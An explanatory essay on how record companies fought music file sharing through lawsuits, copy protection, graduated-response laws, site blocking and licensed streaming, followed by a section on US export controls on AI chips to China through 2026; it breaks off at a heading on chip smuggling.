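The RIAA had begun suing users before the Grokster ruling. Its investigators joined a network like anyone else, searched for songs that its members owned and noted the internet addresses of people offering them. The RIAA then demanded the customers' names from internet providers without filing a lawsuit, until an appeals court stopped this in December 2003. After that it sued unnamed "John Does" and asked the judge to order the provider to identify them.

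Record companies filed the first 261 lawsuits on 8 September 2003. One defendant was a twelve-year-old girl in New York public housing, who had to apologise publicly and pay $2,000. By October 2007 the companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people. Most who settled paid between $3,000 and $11,000, since hiring a lawyer usually cost more.

The investigators made mistakes. They accused a grandmother of using Kazaa, which did not run on her Macintosh, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. An internet address identifies a connection, and the person paying for it may not be the one who shared the songs.

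Two defendants took their cases to a jury and became famous. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota mother, to pay record companies $222,000 for sharing 24 songs on Kazaa. The judge ordered a new trial, and a second jury raised the award to $1.92 million. The judge cut that to $54,000, a third jury set it at $1.5 million, and in 2012 an appeals court restored the original $222,000. In 2009 another jury ordered Joel Tenenbaum, a Boston graduate student, to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs. The judge cut the award to a tenth, but the full amount stood in the end.

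### One user's expected penalty

In early 2004 more than 20 million Americans used file-sharing programs, according to a survey by the Pew Internet Project that EFF cites. If the record companies pursued 30,000 of them over five years, the chance of being one was 0.15 percent, or about one in 670. For a user who would have settled for $4,000,

p × F = 0.0015 × $4,000 = $6 over five years

That is $1.20 a year. A lawful download cost 99 cents, so copying saved money for anyone who would otherwise have bought at least two songs a year. The jury awards hardly change this result, because they totaled $897,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 20 million users.

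The record companies could not close the gap by suing more people. Lemley and Reese put the cost of taking even a small copyright case to judgment at up to $250,000, and suing only a fraction of the users could have bankrupted the industry. In 2007 the RIAA found a cheaper method. It sent letters to students through their universities, offering a discount to those who settled before it sued them, and set up a website where they could pay by credit card. In Kleiman's terms, this raised the number of violators it could punish. But the RIAA spread more than 5,400 letters over 160 institutions in the first year, about 34 each, while Kleiman's method would have been to concentrate on a few campuses until sharing there stopped.

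Lemley and Reese had suggested in 2004 that very large judgments against a few users might deter the rest, and the jury awards came close to testing that idea. Yet in *Copyright Backlash* (2011), Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste were still puzzled that infringement had continued while the industry increased the penalties. One explanation is Kleiman's view that people respond less to a rare, heavy penalty than to a likely one. FutureFive New Zealand reported an experiment in which the economist Daniel Zizzo found that raising the probability and size of the punishment clearly reduced unlawful sharing, so people were not indifferent to legal risk.

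### Did sharing fall?

Early evidence conflicted on whether the lawsuits were working. The share of internet users who told Pew that they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in March 2003 to 14 percent by the end of the year. But Pew's researchers acknowledged that the lawsuits had given people a reason to lie, and the market research firm NPD found that sharing rose by 14 percent between September and November.

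Computer scientists at two University of California campuses avoided the problem by measuring traffic on the networks of two large internet carriers from 2002 to 2004, and they found no decline. BigChampagne, which record labels paid to track what people were sharing, counted an average of 8.9 million people connected at any moment in June 2005 and 10 million in May 2006.

EFF concludes that the lawsuits failed and that sharing was more popular than ever. Its own figures are a little less clear for the last years of the campaign. In 2007, BigChampagne's average was 9.35 million users, below the count for May 2006, and NPD found that the proportion of people who shared files stayed constant, although each downloaded more. The number of users may have reached its natural limit, or the lawsuits may have discouraged newcomers. Broadband was spreading quickly, so sharing might have grown faster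 without the lawsuits.

The RIAA called the lawsuits a "strong deterrent". Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, disagreed in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008), saying the evidence did not support that claim. He accepted that some people had stopped sharing files, but thought others might now be copying from friends, where investigators could not see them. In December 2008 the RIAA announced that it would stop bringing new cases against large numbers of users. *Copyright Alert Enforcement* (Depoorter and Van Hiel, 2015) describes how copyright owners turned instead to warnings sent through internet providers.

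### Why people kept offering files

The expected penalty explains why people kept downloading, but not why they kept offering files. The RIAA sued only those who offered files. If a tenth of the 20 million users did so, each of them faced ten times the average risk, or an expected penalty of $12 a year. They gained nothing when strangers downloaded their files. Anyone who cared only about money would have switched off sharing and kept downloading, and if everybody had done that, the networks would have had no files.

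Many people switched off sharing. Biddle and colleagues cite measurements showing that a tiny fraction of Gnutella users supplied most of the files, and they thought this was partly due to fear of legal action. But enough people kept sharing to keep the networks supplied, which the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz attributed to "charismatic code". Users could see thousands of people offering songs but could not easily see those who only took. This made users seem more generous than they were, and people who believed that others were giving felt that they should give too. Wu calls this an illusion of reciprocity.

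The programs' default settings weaken the argument somewhat. Grokster's program put each downloaded song in a folder that other users could copy from, so some people shared songs because they had never changed the setting. But the RIAA's lawsuits were in the news for years, and users who had heard about them and still left the folder open had at least decided not to bother closing it.

### What people thought of copying

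The norm that mattered inside the file-sharing networks encouraged people to break the law, and few people outside them felt strongly that they should obey it. Wu argues that file-sharing programs benefited from looking more like home copying than like shoplifting. In a 2006 Los Angeles Times poll, 69 percent of teenagers aged 12 to 17 thought it was legal to copy a CD they owned for a friend.

The record companies had never needed the public to believe that copying was wrong. In *This American Copyright Life*, Menell (2014) recalls splicing together hit songs for a high school slide show in the 1970s without thinking about copyright. In January 2000, by then a law professor at Berkeley, he asked a class how Napster might affect the supply of new music. The students were too excited about getting almost any recording free to consider the question.

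The lawsuits were partly meant to teach people that copying was wrong, but people also learn from publicity about lawbreaking how common it is. News of enforcement strengthened the belief among people who had never shared files that others were downloading, according to *Depoorter and Vanneste (2006)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research. That could matter a good deal, because in an experiment described by CREATe, a British research centre, people's sense of what was acceptable closely followed what others actually did. Making people aware that a seller had worked on the product reduced unlawful downloading by only about 5 percent.

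But the evidence for a backlash is mixed. The same 2006 study found that severe penalties did not turn people against copyright if they had never shared files. Copyright Evidence's *Levin, Dato-On and Manolis (2007)* reports that severe threats seemed to work, while other people's opinions discouraged downloading only among light users who faced little threat. Harsh penalties may have lost the record companies some goodwill, but the rule had little support to begin with.

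Norms can protect copyright where musicians give something in return. Jam bands, rock groups known for long improvised concerts, let fans record their shows and share the recordings. Goldman's *Schultz on Copyright, Social Norms and “Jam Bands”* describes how the fans in turn refused to copy the bands' studio albums and sometimes told the bands' lawyers about people who did. These fans cared about one another's opinion and did not want to cheat the band, while a Kazaa user copying a hit from a stranger had no such community or loyalty to the musician.

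### How copy protection works

If neither punishment nor conscience stopped people from copying music, record companies could try to make copying impossible. They could use digital rights management (DRM), which scrambles a song and attaches a licence with rules such as "play on these three computers". The customer's player unscrambles the song only if the rules allow it.

Ordinary encryption protects a message from an outsider who lacks the key. With DRM, the customer who is supposed to hear the song might also copy it. The customer's player must contain the key but keep it hidden from the customer. Engineers can make the key hard to find, but the customer can spend as long as they like looking for it.

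Breaking one player can be enough to defeat a whole copy protection system. Film studios scrambled DVDs with a scheme called CSS, and in 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled them. Anyone who had the program could then unscramble DVDs without understanding how it worked.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibited people from breaking copy protection and from supplying tools to break it. There were far fewer toolmakers than copiers, so targeting them looked like a practical way to limit copying. The Act kept DVD-copying software out of ordinary shops. But the code for DeCSS, a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, spread through websites and newsgroups. People even printed it on T-shirts, much as opponents of export controls had printed encryption code in books.

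### Why one copy is enough

The Microsoft engineers thought that even a much better lock would not stop people from sharing music. Their argument had three premises:

1. Some of the people who receive any widely sold work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, a single unprotected copy can supply everyone. *DarkNet* (2002), on the computer scientist Ed Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

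Suppose a million people want a song, and everyone who has an unprotected copy passes one on each day, so the number of copies doubles daily. If the copy protection fails for one customer in a thousand, there are 1,000 unprotected copies at first and about a million after ten days. If engineers make the protection a thousand times better, so that only one customer breaks it, reaching a million copies takes about twenty days, only ten days longer.

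For music, the first premise was true even before anyone broke copy protection, because the record companies kept selling the same songs on unprotected CDs. The second premise depends on norms, as the jam bands' fans show. The third was still doubtful for films in 2002, when most people had dial-up connections and a film took far longer to download than a song.

Biddle and colleagues recognised that the argument also depended on people being able to find the copy. They wrote that even a weak lock would be highly effective if everyone shared only within small, separate groups of friends, because someone in each group would have to break it again. But they expected real groups to overlap, so popular songs would still spread.

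Their commercial conclusion was unusual for employees of a company that sold DRM. A copy-protected song is worth less to an honest customer than the free copy, which plays on anything. A shop that adds stricter copy protection therefore drives away buyers without stopping piracy, and would probably earn more by selling unprotected files and competing on convenience and price.

### How the record companies gave up locks on downloads

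Copy protection could seriously harm paying customers. In 2005 Sony BMG, then one of the four largest record companies, sold millions of CDs that installed copy protection software when played on a Windows computer. One of the programs, XCP, hid itself with a rootkit, a technique intruders use to hide their software. That October a security researcher, Mark Russinovich, found it on his own computer. Within days others had written malicious programs that used XCP to hide, and Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. The company recalled the discs and settled lawsuits from customers and state governments.

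The discs had to work in ordinary CD players, so the music was not scrambled and a buyer with a different kind of computer could copy it as usual. People who downloaded the album illegally got the songs without the rootkit.

Locks on downloads lasted a few years longer. Songs from Apple's iTunes store played on Apple's iPod but not on rival players, and iPods could not play other shops' protected files. The record companies worried that this gave Apple too much power over prices. Selling unprotected files let them reach iPod owners through other shops, such as Amazon. EMI began doing so in 2007, and by 2008 the other large companies had followed with at least part of their catalogues. In January 2009 Apple announced that it would remove the locks from all the music it sold. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to give up DRM, in addition to its failure to stop copying.

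### Where copy protection survived

Subscription services kept copy protection. Subscribers expect to lose access when they cancel, so they have less reason to object to it than people who buy a song and find it won't play on a new device. Without copy protection, someone could subscribe for a month, save thousands of songs and cancel. It only has to make saving the catalogue more trouble than paying for another month, since the songs have probably been on file-sharing networks for years anyway.

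Unlike CDs, DVDs were scrambled from the start. Biddle and colleagues noted that DVDs far exceeded the industry's expectations, even though DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling, existed for most of that time. Films were slow to download and cheap to rent, and most people did not look for a way around the scrambling. The studios also controlled the keys needed to make DVD players, and manufacturers had to accept the studios' conditions to get one. Those conditions still restricted what law-abiding companies could build after the scrambling was broken.

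Video games are easier to protect than songs. Somebody can copy a song by recording it once as it plays, whereas a game is a program that can keep checking whether it is running on an authorised machine. Hackers eventually remove most such checks, but publishers earn much of their money in the first weeks after release, so even a short delay is worth paying for. Many games also run partly on the publisher's servers, so a player with a complete illegal copy of the disc may still be unable to join an online match.

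## Music file sharing, 2003 to 2026: licensed services and intermediaries

Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003, a few months before the record companies began suing file sharers. It sold single songs for 99 cents with the companies' permission and paid them about 70 percent of the price. Customers could search for a song by name and trust the file to be complete and correctly labelled, while on a file-sharing network they had to hunt for a good copy and risk downloading malicious software. But file sharing was free, and filling a 1,000-song player from Apple's store cost $990.

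From 2008 Spotify, a Swedish company, let people play anything in a large catalogue for a monthly fee, or free with advertisements, instead of charging per song. By early 2015 it had 60 million users, a quarter of whom paid, typically $10 a month.

Spotify needed licences from the record companies because its users choose what they hear. The companies could afford to license their catalogues for a flat fee, since an extra play costs almost nothing to supply. They earned about 0.7 cents per play, including plays of songs the listener would never have bought. Listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, can't pick individual songs, so it could use an American compulsory licence, which the record companies could not refuse. It paid 0.14 cents per play in 2015.

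### How a subscription competes with a free copy

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) model the listener's choice in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*. A song is worth v to the listener and costs p in a shop. Copying it illegally is free but involves some trouble, g, including time spent searching and any guilt. The listener buys the song if p is less than both v and g, copies it if g is less than both v and p, and otherwise goes without.

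Suppose a listener would enjoy 100 songs this month and values each at 30 cents. At 99 cents they buy none. If copying a song is 15 cents' worth of trouble, the listener gains 15 cents on each, or $15 in all. A $10 subscription gives them $30 worth of music and leaves a gain of $20, so they subscribe. If copying gets easier and g drops to 5 cents, copying is worth $25 and they cancel. For somebody who would otherwise copy all the songs, a subscription is the better choice when

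subscription price < number of songs × g

Here the listener chooses the subscription as long as g is above 10 cents. A record company can therefore win this listener over by making the service cheaper or piracy more troublesome. A service that is pleasant to use also helps, because it adds value that the free copy lacks. Spotify's free version suits people whose g is too low for them to pay anything. Oxera, an economics consultancy, describes a 2013 model by Thomes in which a free version with advertisements can make a profit and reduce piracy.

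### Did Spotify replace piracy?

Aguiar and Waldfogel used differences in Spotify's growth across countries to estimate its effect on BitTorrent downloads. For 21 countries between April and December 2013, they compared weekly plays of Spotify's 50 most popular songs with downloads of music by 8,000 artists. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same week.

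Artists with more streams also had more illegal downloads, but this may only reflect their popularity. In the country totals, by contrast, people illegally downloaded one fewer track for every 47 additional streams.

Streaming also reduced lawful sales. Using American data through March 2015, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that 137 streams replaced one paid download. Record companies earned about 96 cents from those streams and would have earned 82 cents from the download. Given the uncertainty in both figures, Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that Spotify had left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged.

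The sales estimate is fragile. The 2013 data for all 21 countries implied one lost sale for every 43 streams, about three times the American rate, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out the United States. The piracy estimate assumes that Spotify's growth in a country was unrelated to other changes that affected copying there. It also covers only BitTorrent, so a listener who moved to another illegal source would look like one who had stopped copying. The journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), considered several streaming services together and could not separate their effects. It still found that streaming displaced piracy and that the gains and losses in revenue roughly cancelled out.

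### Who lost money

The world's recorded-music revenue fell from nearly $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014). Studies attributed anywhere from a fifth to all of the decline to file sharing, according to conference slides by Danaher and colleagues. That would be between $2.4 billion and $12 billion in 2010 alone. Legal download stores also caused some of the decline, because people who switched from CDs to downloads tended to buy one or two songs instead of the album.

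Revenue was lowest in 2014, at $13.1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* (2026). It has grown every year since. IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, reported revenue of $31.7 billion in 2025 and 837 million users of paid subscription accounts in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Streaming brought in 69.6 percent of the total. Downloads and other digital formats, which include iTunes sales, brought in 2.5 percent.

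IFPI recalculates past years as exchange rates change, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable. For example, it originally reported about $14 billion for 2014. Inflation affects the comparison more, since the $27 billion of 2000 would be about $50 billion in 2025 dollars. The industry's income is therefore still well below its 2000 level after eleven years of growth.

Record companies and musicians bore this loss, while listeners got far more music for their money. Musicians complained about the payments from licensed services as well as about piracy. David Lowery, who wrote the song "Low", said that Pandora had paid him $16.89 for a million plays. According to IFPI, the three largest record companies raised the share of their revenue that they paid to artists from 31.0 percent in 2016 to 35.5 percent in 2024. Some musicians gained from cheap digital distribution. A lecture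 in the University of Zurich's *Digitization and music* describes independent artists who had hits after no large company had thought them worth signing.

### Warnings to file sharers in France

While the licensed services were growing, several governments tried to make copying riskier with the help of internet providers. In 2009, France passed a law that set up an agency, HADOPI, to run a system known as graduated response. When a copyright owner reported an internet connection, the agency could e-mail the account holder a warning. A second report led to a registered letter. After a third within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the account for up to a month.

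Danaher and colleagues compared the four largest record companies' weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales kept pace with the others until March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and many people in France began searching for "HADOPI" online. Over the next two years, French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than if they had kept pace with the others.

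The agency did not send its first warning until September 2010, and it had punished nobody by the end of the study. If the law caused the increase, it did so through what people had heard about it. But news reports may also have told people about legal shops, and the agency later ran a campaign to promote them. The researchers could not separate the effect of education from that of fear of punishment.

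Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* (2012) suggested instead that more French people began to use iTunes because they had bought iPhones. The researchers replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in France as in the comparison countries. It grew fastest in Spain, where iTunes sales showed no meaningful increase relative to the other countries.

French sales rose by an estimated 30 percent for rap and hip hop, which people copied most, 17 percent for rock and pop, and 7 percent for classical, jazz, folk and Christian music. One would expect this pattern if the law had reduced copying, but the estimates were so imprecise that the differences between genres could be due to chance.

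A comparison between one country and five others can't rule out that some other event in France in the spring of 2009 caused the difference. Downloads were only about a fifth of French music sales. The researchers estimated that the law brought in €13.8 million a year through iTunes, while the agency reportedly cost about €12 million a year to run. IFPI paid one of the researchers, Brett Danaher, to present the results and write a simplified version for its own use, although the team did the research independently.

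Other evidence is less favourable to the law. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* used a survey of French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect. Some well-informed users had moved to sources that the agency did not monitor. *Graduated response policies to digital piracy* examined such laws in six countries and found no increase in cinema revenue, though people may not see downloading a film as a substitute for going to the cinema.

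### Sweden's law and its fading effect

From 1 April 2009, a Swedish law let copyright owners obtain the personal details of people they suspected of file sharing. The country's internet traffic dropped noticeably the next day, according to TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014).

*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. In the first six months, the law reduced internet traffic by 16 percent and increased music sales by 36 percent. Both effects then almost disappeared. Later researchers attributed the fading to lax enforcement, so file sharers may have learned that the risk was smaller than they had feared.

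The traffic figure includes everything Swedes did online, so it measures file sharing only indirectly. The estimates also hold only if Norway and Finland show what would have happened in Sweden without the law. Spotify had opened in Sweden the previous autumn and may have affected sales, but its growth would not explain why traffic recovered. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

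### Blocking one website or many

British courts instead ordered internet providers to block pirate websites. The provider stops translating the site's name into a numeric address, so the customer's browser can't find it. The site stays online, and customers can still reach it under a new name or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three rounds of blocking in Britain. The blocks applied to everyone in the country, which left no unaffected group, so the study compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had seldom or never used them. It used browsing records from a market research company's panel, including those of 24,620 people for the 2014 round.

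| Sites blocked | Visits to paid streaming sites by users of the blocked sites | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | No lasting increase | More visits to other BitTorrent sites and VPNs |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Up 8% | Fewer visits to sites that store pirated files; more to VPNs |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Up 7% to 12% | Fewer visits to pirate sites that were still open |

The researchers think the later rounds of blocking worked because they made piracy less convenient. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses several has to find a new one, learn how to use it and decide whether to trust it. In 2013, visits fell at the storage sites whose files people found through some of the blocked sites, but there was no such drop at BitTorrent sites that remained open, whereas general fear of the law would have reduced all kinds of piracy.

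Studies elsewhere found similar results. When Dutch providers blocked The Pirate Bay, total piracy did not fall for long. After the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated films, new sites replaced it and lawful viewing did not increase. Closing Megaupload had more effect because the site itself stored a vast number of pirated files, so links to them across the web stopped working. Hollywood studios' digital revenue then rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent.

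The British study has several weaknesses as evidence about music. It measured visits to film and television services, and only for three months after each round of blocking. The heaviest users in any three-month period tend to be less active later, with or without a block. This could exaggerate the drop in piracy, but it is less likely to explain the increase in lawful viewing. The 2013 result came from only ten groups of users and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance under a stricter test.

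The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, gave money to the researchers' centre. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees the right to publish results regardless of what the studios think of them. A 2024 follow-up by several of the same researchers also found that blocking increased lawful viewing, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

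### Cox v. Sony

American record companies wanted internet providers to disconnect customers who kept sharing music. A monitoring company working for Sony Music sent the large provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices of suspected infringement over about two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Sony and other copyright owners sued Cox in 2018, arguing that it had kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

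The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and overturned the verdict on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement in only two situations:

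- It encouraged them to infringe, as Grokster did when it courted former Napster users.
- It provided a service tailored to infringement. Internet access has many lawful uses, so it doesn't qualify.

A separate rule, vicarious liability, still applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it. The record companies had already lost their vicarious liability claim in the appeals court, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. Most providers also charge a flat fee.

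The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Thomas wrote that this protection is only a defence and creates no duty to disconnect anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to follow the Act's conditions. She would still have allowed liability when a provider knew whom it was helping and how. The law firm Procopio notes that the notices to Cox didn't meet that standard because they identified internet connections rather than people.

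*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit had relied on that test against Napster. Copyright owners can still sue individual file sharers, but they would face the same problem the RIAA had with its 30,000 cases. Congress could change the law, but for now the decision makes it harder to hold online platforms and AI companies liable for what their users do.

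### Copying from the licensed services

Stream-ripping lets people copy songs without using a file-sharing network. A program or website saves the sound from a licensed stream, such as a music video on YouTube, as an ordinary file, which the user can play offline without advertisements or a subscription. Blocking file-sharing sites doesn't stop this copying, because the copies come from the licensed service. The Microsoft engineers had assumed that some customers would always receive music in a form they could copy, and free streaming supplies music in that form to everyone.

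Revenue figures don't measure how common copying is, because one person may pay for a subscription and still rip songs, while another may have stopped copying without paying for anything. IFPI's announcement of the 2025 results gives the number of subscribers but no estimate of how many people still copy music. It describes streaming fraud as the growing threat. In this fraud, people use artificial plays of fake or manipulated recordings to collect money meant for musicians. It is profitable only because so much of the industry's money now passes through streaming services.

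### A better product or inconvenient piracy?

The recovery may have happened because streaming was better than piracy, or because the remaining enforcement kept piracy inconvenient, which helped streaming succeed. Both explanations fit the model above, in which people subscribe when the price is less than the total trouble of copying.

The timing suggests that a better product, more than enforcement, drew people away from file sharing. From 2003 to 2008 the record companies sued users while Apple sold lawful downloads, yet file sharing did not clearly fall. The companies then stopped suing large numbers of people, and revenue began its long recovery several years later, as subscriptions spread. Growth since 2014 has also been worldwide, although enforcement differed from country to country. In 2025 revenue rose in every region, and by 15 percent or more in Latin America, the Middle East and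 North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. People were leaving BitTorrent while it was still free and available, as one would expect if a lawful product had taken the place of enforcement.

The studies of enforcement show smaller or shorter effects. Sweden's law worked for about six months, and blocking a single site had no lasting benefit. The French result lasted for the two years of the study, but its cause is unclear. Even if all these estimates are right, the increases in lawful use or sales were only 7 to 36 percent, whereas the industry's revenue has more than doubled since 2014.

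But enforcement may affect what a service can charge. Aguiar and Waldfogel suggest that users might return to piracy if record companies' terms forced Spotify to charge, say, $25 a month. A rule too weak to stop copying can still support a price of $10 by keeping g from falling to zero. None of the studies measured what people would pay if piracy carried no legal risk and every pirate site were easy to find.

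Copyright also remained enforceable against companies. Apple and Spotify bought licences because the record companies could have sued them as they had sued Napster. If any large technology company could lawfully give away every song, few people would pay for a subscription. The industry saw something like this with websites that let users upload music. *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (WIPO, 2025), by an IFPI author, describes platforms that distributed unlicensed music while claiming legal protection as a major obstacle to growth in 2014. That is the industry's own view, but listeners clearly had less reason to pay for music they could get free.

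The most likely explanation is therefore that licensed services won over listeners, whom the law could not reach, by offering a better product, and that the law protected these services from rival companies offering the same music for free. Warnings and website blocks probably helped a little. The Cox decision will help test this, because American providers now have much less reason to disconnect repeat infringers. If US subscriptions hold up as well as those in similar countries, the threat of disconnection was probably never an important reason to pay.

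## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a song, which anyone can copy for free, an advanced AI chip has to be made in a factory that costs billions of dollars. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most capable AI chips to China, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies and the country's military could use for AI. Smugglers have since taken hundreds of thousands of these chips into China, and Chinese companies have rented others in nearby countries, mostly legally. By late 2026 officials were trying to close both routes with a new rule for data centres and technology that checks chips' locations.

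### Why officials chose chips

A company needs data, algorithms and compute, or computing power, to train an AI model. Data and algorithms are information, so they can cross a border as easily as PGP did. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the case for controlling compute instead. They pointed to four features of AI chips:

- Large numbers of them are hard to hide. A leading AI company trains a model on many thousands of chips at once, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town.
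- Sellers can withhold them. Nobody can keep a particular person from using a program that is already on the internet, but a chip in one company's data centre is not available to anyone else unless the owner agrees.
- Officials can count them and measure how fast each one calculates.
- Very few companies make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

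The last feature makes chips a chokepoint. A foreign buyer of encryption in 1999 could choose from hundreds of products, whereas a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has few alternatives, chiefly Huawei. American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the encryption controls under an earlier name, warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could break US law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

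Enforcing export controls at a chokepoint such as TSMC depends on how well the company knows its customers. CSIS mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC. Limits on chips can also only delay access to a given AI capability, because the compute it requires keeps falling.

### Six changes in four years

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China |
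| November 2023 | It adjusts the technical limits to cover more chips, and extends the requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
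| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and requires licences for five more countries |

Nvidia got around the first rule by making two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to other chips put them just outside the limits. BIS responded a year later with a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as closing loopholes.

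The changes also left companies unsure which rules were in force. In May 2026 BIS had to remind them that they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The requirement was two and a half years old, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had not changed it.

The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS used to presume it would refuse any application to sell such a chip to China, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing, and check who will use them, including remotely (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing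 Commodities*). Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for this testing, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) expressed doubt that anyone could verify how buyers inside China use the chips. A company can move them after import or hide its real owner behind a shell company, and China deliberately mixes civilian and military work.

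Few H200s have reached mainland China so far, partly because the Chinese government has held them back. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Licensed sales might draw buyers away from smugglers, as Spotify drew listeners away from piracy, but 40,000 chips are too few to test the idea.

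### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. By Grunewald's figures, Megaspeed imported more than three times as many chips as mainland China has received under the H200 licences.

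BIS (2026) announced a rule against such arrangements on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

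The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. To rate a chip, officials multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

rating of one H200 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can therefore rent out about 750 H200s, or fewer chips of a faster model, to such customers before the rule applies. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators who already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk restrictions on future purchases. BIS separately began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers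 based in the United States. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rule makes data centre operators gatekeepers. They have a stronger reason to cooperate than Cox had when record companies wanted it to disconnect file sharers, because an operator that loses access to new Nvidia chips will soon lose its customers. But operators need to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and the rule may face legal challenges. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals "contestable". Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide and would support legislation to give it a firmer legal basis.

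### How smuggled chips reach China

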